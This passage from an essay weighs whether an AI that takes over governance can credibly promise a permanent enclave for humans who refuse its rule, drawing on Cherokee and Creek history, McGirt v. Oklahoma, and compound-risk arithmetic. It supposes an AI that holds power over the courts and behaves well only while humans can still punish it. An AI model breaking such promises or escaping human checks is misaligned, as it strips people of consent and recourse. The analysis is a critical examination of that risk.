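Premise 3, that people who leave are not subject to the new order, would be in doubt if the AI could close the enclave at any time, even if it probably wouldn't. The Cherokee ran their own schools and courts in Oklahoma, but their right to do so turned out to depend on Congress. People in the enclave might govern themselves for centuries and still avoid any decision that could annoy the AI.

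A doubtful promise also weakens premise 2, that people who stay have consented. A woman might want to live under human government but expect the AI to close the enclave within her children's lifetime. If she stays put to avoid moving her family twice, her decision shows that she distrusts the AI, not that she agrees to its rule, yet the organisers would count her as a supporter. And if they had falsely promised that the enclave was permanent, even people who stayed gladly would have agreed on false information, and some of them would have been relying on being able to leave later.

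Small risks add up over the periods a handover involves. If the chance of losing the enclave is p each year, the chance that it survives n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. At 0.1 percent a year, it would probably last a century but would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. To be 90 percent sure that it would last 10,000 years, refusers would need an annual risk of about 1 in 95,000, which is lower than any government has ever offered.

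Courts can sometimes enforce a broken promise. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that Congress had never formally abolished the reservation of the Creek, neighbours of the Cherokee, and an Oklahoma court soon reached the same conclusion about the Cherokee reservation. The rulings restored some of the tribes' legal powers more than a century late, but didn't give back the farms. They were possible only because the stronger party had judges it was willing to obey. If the AI that made the promise also ran the courts, people who opted out would have nobody else to appeal to.

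The organisers could reduce the risk by setting up the enclave a generation before giving the AI any authority that people couldn't take back. Refusers would have time to build their own defences, and everyone else could see whether the AI respected the border. But this would only show how the AI behaved while humans could still punish it for crossing. The Cherokee governed themselves in the west for decades before settlers wanted that land too.
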